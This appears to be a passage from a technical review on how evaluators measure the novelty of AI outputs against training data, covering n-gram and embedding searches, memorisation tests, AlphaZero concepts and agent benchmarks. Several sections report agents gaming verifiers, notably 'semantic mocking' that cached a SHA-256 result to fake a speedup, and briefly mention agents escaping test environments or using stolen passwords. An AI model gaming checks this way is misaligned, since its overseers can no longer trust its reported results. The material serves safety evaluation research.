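Reading the whole corpus for every n-gram would take far too long. The Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and email, contains 334 billion tokens. Merrill and colleagues indexed it with a technique that geneticists use to search genomes. The index records which tokens follow each run of text in the corpus. A search goes through the output one token at a time, adding each token to the current run. If the next token never follows that run in the corpus, the search drops tokens from the start of the run until it finds a match. Search time depends on the length of the output and not on the size of the corpus, but the index needs about 29 bytes of memory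 per token, or nearly 10 terabytes for the Pile.

### How much models copy

An earlier set of tests, RAVEN, covered grammar as well as wording. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) applied it to four models in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* Three were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-2, on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 passages from outside its training set, with the original human continuations as the baseline.

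In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17% to 22%, compared with 31%. But for runs of more than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. The models mostly used familiar short phrases but joined them in unfamiliar ways, which is roughly what Boden means by combinational creativity.

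RAVEN's best-known result concerns grammar. Among the sentences produced by Transformer-XL, one of the Wikipedia models, 83% had a syntactic structure that no training sentence had. This is not strong evidence of originality, because the figure for the human text was 82%. Sentences can be built in so many ways that most are new in this sense, whoever writes them. For GPT-2, whose training corpus was about 75 times as large, the figures were 67% for the model and 65% for people.

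Despite high average novelty, GPT-2 sometimes copied training passages more than 1,000 words long. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repetition in the training text is the cause, because the copied runs of 100 words or more occurred there over ten times on average, while a randomly chosen run of that length typically occurs once. For example, Wikipedia has 159 formulaic articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition. All three models trained on Wikipedia generated the same 100-word run from these articles, and that run occurs 56 times in the training set. A model's average novelty doesn't show whether a particular output is new, so an evaluator has to search the training text for that output.

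The results also depend on how a model picks each word, which is set separately from its training. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and in the main experiments McCoy and colleagues let it choose only among the 40 most probable. When they let it choose among all of them, even its short runs were more novel than the human baseline, but the writing got worse. Merrill and colleagues found a similar effect in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-weight model trained on the Pile. Under ordinary random sampling, 93% of its 10-grams were new, compared with 69% when it always took the most probable token.

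### Choosing human text for comparison

Some overlap with the corpus is inevitable, so a model's novelty score should be compared with the score for human writing. A natural choice is text from the same collection that the developers held back from training. Merrill, Smith and Elazar made that comparison in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models*, an earlier workshop version of the Pythia study, and found that the models' text tended to be more novel than the human text.

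The held-back text was a poor baseline because the Pile contains many duplicates. A quarter of the held-back documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% appeared there in full. For the final version, Merrill and colleagues switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's collection date. This reversed the result for runs of more than four tokens, with the model now producing a smaller share of new runs than the human text. For example, 98% of the 10-grams in the human text were new, compared with 93% of the model's. For pairs of tokens, the model's share was slightly higher, at 8% compared with 5%.

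This is nearly the opposite of McCoy and colleagues' pattern, in which models were less novel than people in short runs and more novel in long ones. The two studies used different models, corpora, baselines and sampling methods, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Model size may be part of the reason, since the average longest match grew from 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 in the largest, compared with 4.7 in the newer human text. But McCoy and colleagues found no clear effect of size among four versions of GPT-2.

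### Memory or prediction

A match can occur without memorisation. A model that completes "please do not hesitate to" with "contact me" may have memorised an email or may have predicted the most likely words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by running the same test on text that the model cannot have memorised.

Researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training text is public, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued each one exactly. They took 5,000 passages from the training text and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the training text ended. The model matched the next 10 tokens in 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so ordinary prediction would account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were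 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training text.

The test becomes more flexible if the score is the probability that the model gives to the exact continuation. An evaluator calculates this for the passage in question and for N unseen passages of the same kind, called controls. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

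If 2 of 99 controls score at least as high as the passage, p is 3/100. If none do, p is 1/100, the lowest value possible with 99 controls, so a stricter claim needs more of them. The controls also have to resemble the passage in source, format and length, and finding such controls is often the hard part. For a Sherlock Holmes story, for example, there are no new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use. The model may still have memorised a passage that fails the test, in a form that this prompt does not bring out.

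Controls are also useful for checking results from elaborate prompts. One method searches for a strange prompt, shorter than the target sentence, that makes a model produce that sentence, and success is taken as proof of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, to produce a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then got the same model to produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, which it could not have memorised because he made it in 2026, long after the model was trained. Evaluators who try thousands of prompts until an agent misbehaves face the same problem, because the prompt may have supplied the behaviour they attribute to the model.

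A model can also memorise text that it will almost never produce. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, pairing each with a newer book by the same author. They set the threshold for memorisation just above the highest probability that the model gave to any passage of the newer book, after removing quotations from older works, such as the repeated lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the book paired with *The Hunger Games*. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

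Researchers disagree about what "unseen" means. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as part of the training set if even one of its n-grams occurs in it, and argues that models can complete some texts word for word even when none of their n-grams occur in it. That would make verbatim output weak evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen texts had near-duplicates in the training data, and that learning from a near-duplicate is in effect learning from the text. Their reply is convincing about memorisation, but it also means that an exact search can miss a text when the training data contains a version that differs by only a few words.

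### Searching by meaning

Word matching cannot detect paraphrase. "The lift is out of order" and "the elevator has broken down" share only the word "the". Merrill and colleagues therefore suggest treating n-gram novelty as an upper bound on novelty of meaning, since a text can repeat an old meaning in new words but rarely gives copied words a new meaning.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, which they presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, search for similar meanings instead. They use an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes for a passage. Passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when the directions are identical. If φ(y) is the embedding of output y, then

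novelty(y) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all passages d in the corpus

This is the nearest-neighbour formula again, with an embedding as the behaviour description. In practice the search has three stages:

1. Retrieve: cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens, compute an embedding for each, and fetch the 100 passages closest to the output.
2. Rerank: cut the output into chunks of a fixed length, compare each chunk with those 100 passages using a slower and more precise model, and keep the highest similarity. Repeat for lengths from 50 to 500 tokens.
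3. Calibrate: put human-written text from outside the corpus through the same two stages, and divide the model's scores by the median human score.

The last stage is needed because even human text that is certainly absent from the corpus has a similarity well above zero, which varies with length and subject. After calibration, a score of 1 means a chunk is as close to the corpus as typical human writing. If the raw similarity is 0.6 and the human median is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the chunk is less novel than typical human text.

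Davydov and colleagues applied the method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining text. When the models continued a human-written document, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. Without a prompt, the models stayed closer to the corpus, especially in short chunks. The larger SmolLM2 models were less novel than the smaller ones, as in the Pythia results. Davydov and colleagues concluded that models draw on their pretraining text over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested.

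Their most surprising finding is that models with extra training in following instructions were more novel than the corresponding base models. Nonsense is also far from everything in the corpus, so they compared only correct answers to school mathematics problems and to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and rewritten texts that passed a quality threshold. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base version of SmolLM2 replied that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. Both answers counted as correct, although the benchmark's own answer is that the gum passes through, so the correctness filter was evidently not very strict.

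Another example casts more doubt on the finding. When asked how many people are in its family, the instruction-trained model apologised and said that, as an AI, it has no personal experiences. This reply scored 0.52, which makes it look very novel. But as Davydov and colleagues point out, later training had explicitly taught the model such replies, and the search covered only the pretraining text. Instruction-trained models may therefore seem more novel partly because the reference set is incomplete. An evaluator who searched only the pretraining text could likewise mistake a behaviour that developers had rewarded thousands of times for a novel one.

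In one check by Davydov and colleagues, a person compared 149 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and agreed with the score about which answer was more novel or creative in 83% of cases. That is encouraging, but one person's sense of novelty is not evidence about what the corpus contains. When the researchers calibrated against a different set of approved human answers, the main findings held, but two of the instruction-trained models swapped ranks.

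Searches that allow for different wording have found matches that exact searches missed. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which introduces a search tool for corpora of trillions of tokens, lists 36 benchmark questions that only its looser search flagged as possibly present in the training text. A manual check confirmed several, including one about the difference between direct and alternating current. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) combines an embedding search with a language model that judges whether the closest passages are the same problem. The judging step matters because an embedding search always returns a nearest passage, even if nothing in the corpus is close. The paper reports finding several logic puzzles from one benchmark word for word in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, but no duplicates of the problems in another benchmark.

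### Originality and quality in one score

Davydov and colleagues deal with nonsense by discarding it. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, put quality into the score instead. They define originality as the share of n-grams absent from the training text, rate quality from 0 to 1, and take the harmonic mean:

score = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

For an output with originality 0.8 and quality 0.2, the score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so gibberish scores low even when it is very unusual. The formula is also symmetrical, so a polished near-copy with originality 0.2 and quality 0.8 gets 0.32 as well. Telling these two cases apart requires the separate originality and quality scores.

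Padmakumar and colleagues had models finish stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with everyday objects. They searched the training text for runs of four to six tokens from the output, because nearly all shorter runs appeared there and nearly all longer ones did not. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the quality, and its grades correlated moderately well with people's (0.53 to 0.62, depending on the task). Choosing words more randomly raised the score at first, then lowered it as the writing deteriorated.

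The final version, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, from the ICLR 2026 conference, reports that larger models and models trained further after pretraining scored reliably higher because their output quality improved. This is consistent with the finding that larger Pythia models copy more, since a model that copies more can still get a higher combined score if its writing improves enough.

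Like novelty alone, the combined score does not measure how dangerous a behaviour is. A competent break-in that uses a textbook method might get 0.95 for quality and 0.05 for originality, which gives a combined score of 0.095.

Unusual wording is an unreliable measure even of creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in stories by people and models. Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be rated creative, but about 91% of the ratings in the most novel quarter were not creative. GPT-5 wrote of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", which was highly novel but made no sense in its context. About a quarter of the expressions that writers found creative had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only ordinary words.

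### Closed corpora and old plans

All of these novelty scores depend on access to the training text. Researchers have it for Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, but the companies behind the most capable models do not publish theirs. Outsiders can search a large sample of the internet instead, but this can change the answer. Padmakumar and colleagues found that OLMo-7B became more original after further training, whereas an earlier study with a similar n-gram score had found that training on human feedback made models less original. They suggest that the earlier study's use of general internet text, in place of the models' own training data, could explain the disagreement. (They compared only one pair of models, so it could also be a difference between models.)

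A developer can search its own corpus, including the later training examples and rewarded runs that outsiders rarely see. The search takes a lot of computing but is feasible. Davydov and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU hours, mostly to compute embeddings, and can now reuse the result for any new output. A close match would be good evidence that the behaviour is not new to the system, although it would not show that the matching document caused the behaviour.

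Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence than finding one, particularly for agents. An agent's transcript contains many file names, dates and error messages that appear nowhere else, so its n-gram novelty will be high even when the agent is doing routine work such as renaming files. Searching by meaning reduces this problem, but it tends to find passages on the same subject, and the same plan can appear in text about a different subject. For the agent that reserved rooms for meetings that did not exist, the search would probably return passages about calendars and conference rooms. It could easily miss a complaint about hotel guests who put towels on sunloungers at dawn and go back to bed, even though they too are reserving something they are not using.

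## Comparing strategies and solutions instead of wording

An evaluator has to compare strategies to match phantom room bookings with towels on sunloungers. A computer can't search for a strategy the way it searches for a run of words, so someone has to decide how to describe strategies and how to tell whether two are the same. Chess is a good place to start, because players have recorded their games for centuries and a program's strength is easy to measure.

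### Chess ideas missing from human games

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the activity inside AlphaZero's network. The network had none of these concepts before training, so AlphaZero had worked out for itself much that human players already knew.

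*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The paper represents a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z.

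To find v, they made use of the fact that AlphaZero searches ahead before it moves:

1. Take a position, and record the line of play that AlphaZero prefers along with some lines that it considered and rated worse.
2. Record the activations at each step t: z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for a worse one.
3. Find the v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, for which v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step.

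Keeping the total weight small leaves most entries at zero, so v picks out only a few activations. If every entry is zero, v meets every condition, so a solver has to exclude that case. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Nobody has to name a concept first, so the method can find concepts that have no name.

Many of the vectors are useless, for example because they apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it. They used a version that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

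A teachable concept may still be one that people already know. To check for this, Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. They then measured the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it contains. In one late layer, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The raw positions had ranks of 730 and 728, so the difference was not simply due to more varied positions in AlphaZero's games.

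The same analysis, a spectral method called singular value decomposition, gives a set of basic directions for each collection of games. A concept's novelty score depends on how well k directions from each collection can reproduce it:

novelty(v) = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

Suppose there are only three activations. Human games vary in the first two, AlphaZero's games vary in the first and third, and the concept is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The human directions can get no closer to v than (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves an error of length 0.8. AlphaZero's directions reproduce v exactly, so the novelty score is 0.8. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it with less error than the human directions for every k they tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed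 both filters.

The reference set here is a sample of grandmasters' games, as represented by AlphaZero's network. An idea that grandmasters know from analysis at home but rarely get to play could therefore be mistaken for a new one.

In the last check, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

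| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but their counts imply at least 0.3, so the p-value is at least about 0.02.

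A bigger weakness is that no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, although the machine student did. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves.

Even the concepts that passed every test were new only at a certain level of description. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to a square where a black pawn immediately drives it back. The bishop ends up where a more natural move would have put it, but the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, so a later queen sacrifice works. Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues consider the combination new in positions like this one, which would make it combinational creativity in Boden's terms.

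### Agents compared with themselves and with people

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human work. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied agents built on two such models, GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3-32B, in ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They divided each run into episodes. An episode follows one plan from the agent's first proposal until the code runs and earns a valid score.

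They compared each episode with the agent's own earlier episodes in the same run and with the public solutions of human competitors, which numbered between 877 and 3,747 per competition. They call novelty against the agent's own episodes P-creativity and novelty against the human solutions H-creativity. The terms come from Boden, but her P-creativity is novelty against everything a system has met, a far larger reference set than a single run. An agent that switches to a textbook method on its second attempt therefore earns credit for P-creativity even if the textbook was in its pretraining text.

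Three annotators rated the P-creativity of 300 episodes on a five-level scale, from 0 (Routine) to 4 (Transformational). Adjusting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, counts as Routine. Replacing a single model with a combination of models counts as Exploratory, an intermediate level. The annotators agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's α was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

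Bhushan and colleagues then tested which automated scores agreed with these human ratings. GPT-5, using the same rubric, had a rank correlation of 0.73, and three other large models had correlations of about 0.7. The correlation was 0.64 for the embedding distance to the nearest earlier episode, 0.51 for the share of algorithmic concepts that had not appeared before, and 0.50 for the average embedding distance to all earlier episodes. One score, based on the cost of adding an episode to a graph of similar episodes, had a correlation of −0.33, so it tended to be higher when people saw less novelty.

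The nearest-neighbour distance takes much less compute than a model acting as judge, and their confidence intervals overlap slightly, so it is a reasonable way to choose which episodes to examine more closely. Neither is accurate enough to judge a single episode, since a correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half of the variation in the human rankings.

For H-creativity, Bhushan and colleagues used embeddings to find the human solutions nearest to each episode, then had GPT-5 rate the difference from 0 to 4. Having a judge compare every episode with thousands of human solutions would have been too expensive. The GPT-5 agent averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for human solutions that earned gold medals, but only 21% of its runs performed well enough for any medal.

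They measured usefulness separately, as impact:

impact = (score − baseline score) / (top human score − baseline score)

If the baseline score is 50, the best human score is 90 and the agent scores 70, the agent's impact is 0.5. Changes in the GPT-5 agent's P-creativity from one episode to the next were almost uncorrelated with changes in its impact (−0.02). Bhushan and colleagues also examined 92 episodes with very high H-creativity and very low impact. In 87% of them, the agent then refined its approach instead of abandoning it, and the median improvement was zero.

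One of their checks shows that a solution can get a high H-creativity score by being irrelevant to the task. They took solutions that agents had written for one competition and scored them as answers to another. These averaged 2.39, well above any agent's score on its own task. For example, a program that diagnoses plant diseases from photographs would be very novel as an entry in a competition to predict house prices, but it wouldn't predict them. Bhushan and colleagues take the gap between 1.42 and 2.39 as evidence that the agents were exploring with some purpose. That is plausible, but an average of 1.42 could also include some episodes in which the agent strayed from the task.

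The comparison with medal winners also favours the agents. The medal-winning solutions were written after the competitions closed, by people who could study what everyone else had done, so they naturally resemble the public solutions. The 300 human ratings covered only novelty within a run, so they do not directly validate the H-creativity scores.

### Three new approaches and sixteen shortcuts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 engineering tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips or fine-tuning a small model. Each task came with a working program that could be improved, and an automatic verifier scored the result. Each model had three attempts per task, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt. The study examined only each model's best attempt at each task, which gave 252 solutions.

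Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted these into eight categories using the code changes and the agent's notes. In the largest category, 111 solutions (44%) combined several known techniques. People then reviewed every candidate for the novel-approach category and kept only three. Sixteen solutions exploited shortcuts in the evaluation. The rubric's examples of shortcuts include working out which random numbers the verifier will use and returning answers prepared in advance.

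The three novel approaches came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which had the highest overall score. Kimi's solution predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how parts of the picture were moving. Li and colleagues point out that all three used familiar components in ways that don't follow from the standard approach to the task. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the sixteen shortcuts. Shortcuts made up 22% of its solutions, compared with under 4% of those from the other six models combined.

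Li and colleagues conclude that when agents depart from standard techniques, they are more likely to exploit a loophole than to produce a validated new approach. Safety evaluators therefore have reason to check whether an unfamiliar solution achieved its score legitimately before crediting it. The finding also suggests that pushing agents harder towards the same score could produce more shortcuts rather than better research.

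The ratio of sixteen to three is not very precise, though. Li and colleagues describe human review only for candidates for the novel category, so an AI judge seems to have determined both the count of shortcuts and which solutions people reviewed for novelty. Under the rubric, the judge was to choose an ordinary category when in doubt. Choosing the best of three attempts also favours shortcuts that raise the score and leaves out new ideas that didn't work well. All the tasks were AI engineering problems with automatic verifiers, and Li and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to more open-ended science.

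The rubric has a more serious limitation for safety. Its rule that "Hacking is never novel" would put an agent that invented a way to fool a verifier in the same category as one that used a well-known trick. The rule makes sense if the aim is to reward good research, but a safety evaluator would want to know about a new kind of cheating because existing tests are unlikely to cover it. Labelling each solution twice, once for novelty and once for legitimacy, would keep that information.

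Reward hacking can be unoriginal. In one experiment, Li and colleagues let models write down lessons from one task and use them on another. One of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lessons was a technique it called "semantic mocking". When its next task was to speed up SHA-256, a standard function for computing a digital fingerprint, it calculated the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the function was no faster. Programmers have stored answers for reuse for decades, and the model carried the idea over from its previous task.

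### How the choice of distance changes the verdict

Two evaluators can agree on the reference set and still disagree about novelty because they measure distance differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, a benchmark for innovation by agents, use the nearest-neighbour formula with an added condition:

novelty(s) = C(s) × the smallest value of D(s, h) over all known solutions h

C(s) is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it is not. To calculate the distance D, one AI system summarises both solutions, and a language model then rates from 0 to 4 how much they differ in each of six respects. D is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 add up to 14 out of a possible 24, which gives a distance of 58.3.

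Zhang and colleagues tested D on 50 sets of programs, with every program in a set doing the same job. Programs that differed only superficially, such as in their variable names, had an average distance of 1.0, while those with a different algorithm or implementation averaged 9.75. D is therefore mostly insensitive to cosmetic changes, but it also fails to detect some real ones. In eight sets that people also rated, D was zero for four of the programs with a different algorithm or implementation, whereas the human ratings were zero for only two.

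A solution can pass the validity check and still perform poorly. On a task of classifying microscope images of cells, the best known solution scored 99.76. An agent running on the CodeAct framework scored 0.09, yet its novelty of 83.3 was the highest in the main experiment. Zhang and colleagues say that novelty matters only when performance is also good. No agent in the main experiment beat the best human solution.

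The reference set for the cell images contained only three solutions. Because the formula uses the distance to the nearest one, adding a fourth could have lowered the agent's novelty but not raised it. Novelty scores are therefore not comparable between a benchmark with three known solutions and one with three thousand.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, measure the distance between programs by adding two parts. One is the embedding distance. The other is the share of four-character runs that the programs do not have in common:

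1 − (runs found in both programs) / (runs found in either program)

For example, "x=a+b" contains the runs "x=a+" and "=a+b", while "y=a+b" contains "y=a+" and "=a+b". They share one of three distinct runs, so this part of the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, even though the calculation is the same. Wang and colleagues included this part to penalise lightly edited copies. Renaming one variable would matter much less in a longer program, but renaming everything could make a program seem more novel by this measure than by InnoGym's.

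*GENIE* (2026) scores stories separately on six features, such as plot, setting and perspective, instead of giving each story a single score. A language model writes questions about each feature and answers them for the new story and for a population of other stories. The novelty of a feature is the average difference between the new story's answers and the population's.

To test the method, the researchers changed one feature of a story at a time, separately paraphrased stories, and measured each effect in standard deviations. A new plot raised GENIE's plot score by 0.71, while paraphrasing changed its scores by 0.03 on average. A score based on matching runs of words changed by 0.93 for a new plot and 1.29 for a paraphrase. Embedding distance also changed more for a paraphrase (0.45) than for a new plot (0.22). An evaluator using either of the last two scores could easily mistake a retelling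 for a new story.

Like sparseness, GENIE can miss a copy of a single story because it averages over the whole population. Each writing prompt had about 68 stories, so an exact copy of one of them would hardly lower the score.

Evaluators could also score an agent's features separately, such as its goal, the access it used and whether it concealed anything. The agent with the stolen password would then stand out for the access it used, even if its goal and the files it left behind were ordinary. But the evidence for GENIE so far comes only from stories, and evaluators would still have to choose features that matter for safety.

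### New results and new methods

In the InnoGym formula, Zhang and colleagues define the novelty of the first valid solution to an unsolved problem as infinite, because there are no known solutions to compare it with. This is reasonable for the result, since nobody could have copied it from a published solution, but the method used to reach it may not be new.

One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions made of polynomials that take several numbers and return equally many, such as F(x, y) = (x + y², y). A function's Jacobian determinant describes how much the function stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture states that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial function undoes the original. For F, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the function that turns (u, v) into (u − v², v) undoes F. By July 2026, a counterexample found with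 the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

A mathematician can check a counterexample like this just by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

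The check would give the same result whether the function came from a lucky guess, an old construction with new numbers or a new idea. Tao's remark makes one explanation unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether the model combined known techniques or invented one. To find out, someone would need a record of the steps the model took to reach the function, to compare with techniques mathematicians already had.

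A proof gives an evaluator more to examine because its steps are written out. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Verifying a proof means checking that each step follows from the ones before it, but a valid step need not be new. Specialists can check for novelty separately by comparing the steps with earlier work, though the finished proof may not show how the model found it.

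The same applies to security. If an agent is the first to escape from a particular test environment, its developers can confirm the escape within seconds, but the agent may have used a password that somebody left in a text file.

### When the reference set includes unpublished work

A result that seems new may already have been found by somebody who didn't publish it. People are arguing about whether this happened with an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted for editing genes. Hunt's CNN story, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), describes Anthropic's announcement that its AI agents had discovered an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did.

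Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In a New York Times report, republished by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

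Both sides could be telling the truth, because the answer depends on the reference set:

| Reference set | Is the finding new? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Apparently | A search of the literature |
| All human work, including unpublished work | No, if Mestre is right that the findings match | The Copenhagen team's dated records |
| Claude's training data | Yes, if Anthropic's account is right and no other source contained it | A search of the training data |
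| What people told the agents during the search | Unknown | The agents' full instructions and transcripts |

Independent discovery is also possible, since two groups looking for similar patterns in similar data may well find the same thing. The finding would then be new to Claude but not to the world. If people steered the agents towards it, Claude would be more like Boden's twelve-year-old after an adult had mentioned some of the key ideas. Those people might not have seen the Copenhagen team's work either, because experts in the same field often have the same hunches. Searching published papers could not show which of these explanations is right, because the finding would count as new under all of them.

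## Tests on new combinations and changed rules

A search for earlier versions of a behaviour can overlook a match or be unable to reach it, as with one in an unpublished notebook. Evaluators can instead design tests for which a remembered answer is wrong or unlikely to exist. They can combine familiar skills at random, set problems that differ from the training problems by a chosen amount, or change the rules or surroundings of a familiar task.

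### Random combinations of skills

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) pick several skills and a topic at random and have a model write a short passage that uses all of them. The skills include metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts attention) and self-serving bias. Given four skills and the topic of duelling, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and that only uneven terrain could bring defeat. When the researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves, they averaged more than seven minutes per question.

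With 100 skills, the number of possible sets of five is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

With 100 topics, that makes about 7.5 billion prompts. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has up to 50 billion sentences, or more than six for every prompt, so the number of prompts alone doesn't show that training text couldn't cover them all. The argument that it couldn't works only because the skills and topics are rare.

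Let p_s be the average share of short passages that show a given skill, p_t the average share that are on a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the corpus. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages that match a prompt with k skills is

p_s^k × p_t × L

To estimate the shares, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge thousands of random three-sentence passages from RedPajama. After they dropped 17 common skills, their upper estimates were 1.44% for a skill and 0.22% for a topic. For five skills, the formula gives 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07, so at most 7% of the prompts have a matching passage. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill prompts, in a version of the test that gave no credit for naming a skill outright. Even if it succeeded on every prompt that had a match, more than a third of its successes were new combinations.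 For six skills, at most 0.1% of prompts have a match and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes were new. For four skills, the formula gives 4.7 matching passages per prompt, so this method can't show that any of the successes were new.

The five-skill result is fragile. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and writers don't choose their skills at random. A politician's excuse, for example, may well contain a metaphor, a red herring and a self-serving bias. If matching passages were twice as common as the formula implies, or if GPT-4's unpublished training text were twice the size of RedPajama, those passages could account for all of GPT-4's five-skill successes. The six-skill result could hold even if there were about eighty times as many matching passages as estimated.

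The sample was also small. Yu and colleagues used 100 prompts for each number of skills, and only about 39 of the five-skill prompts would have been free of common skills. A 12% success rate is about five successes, each the best of three attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 27%, which includes the 7% that copying could explain. For six skills there were about three successes, but the lower limit of the interval is still about 2%, far above 0.1%.

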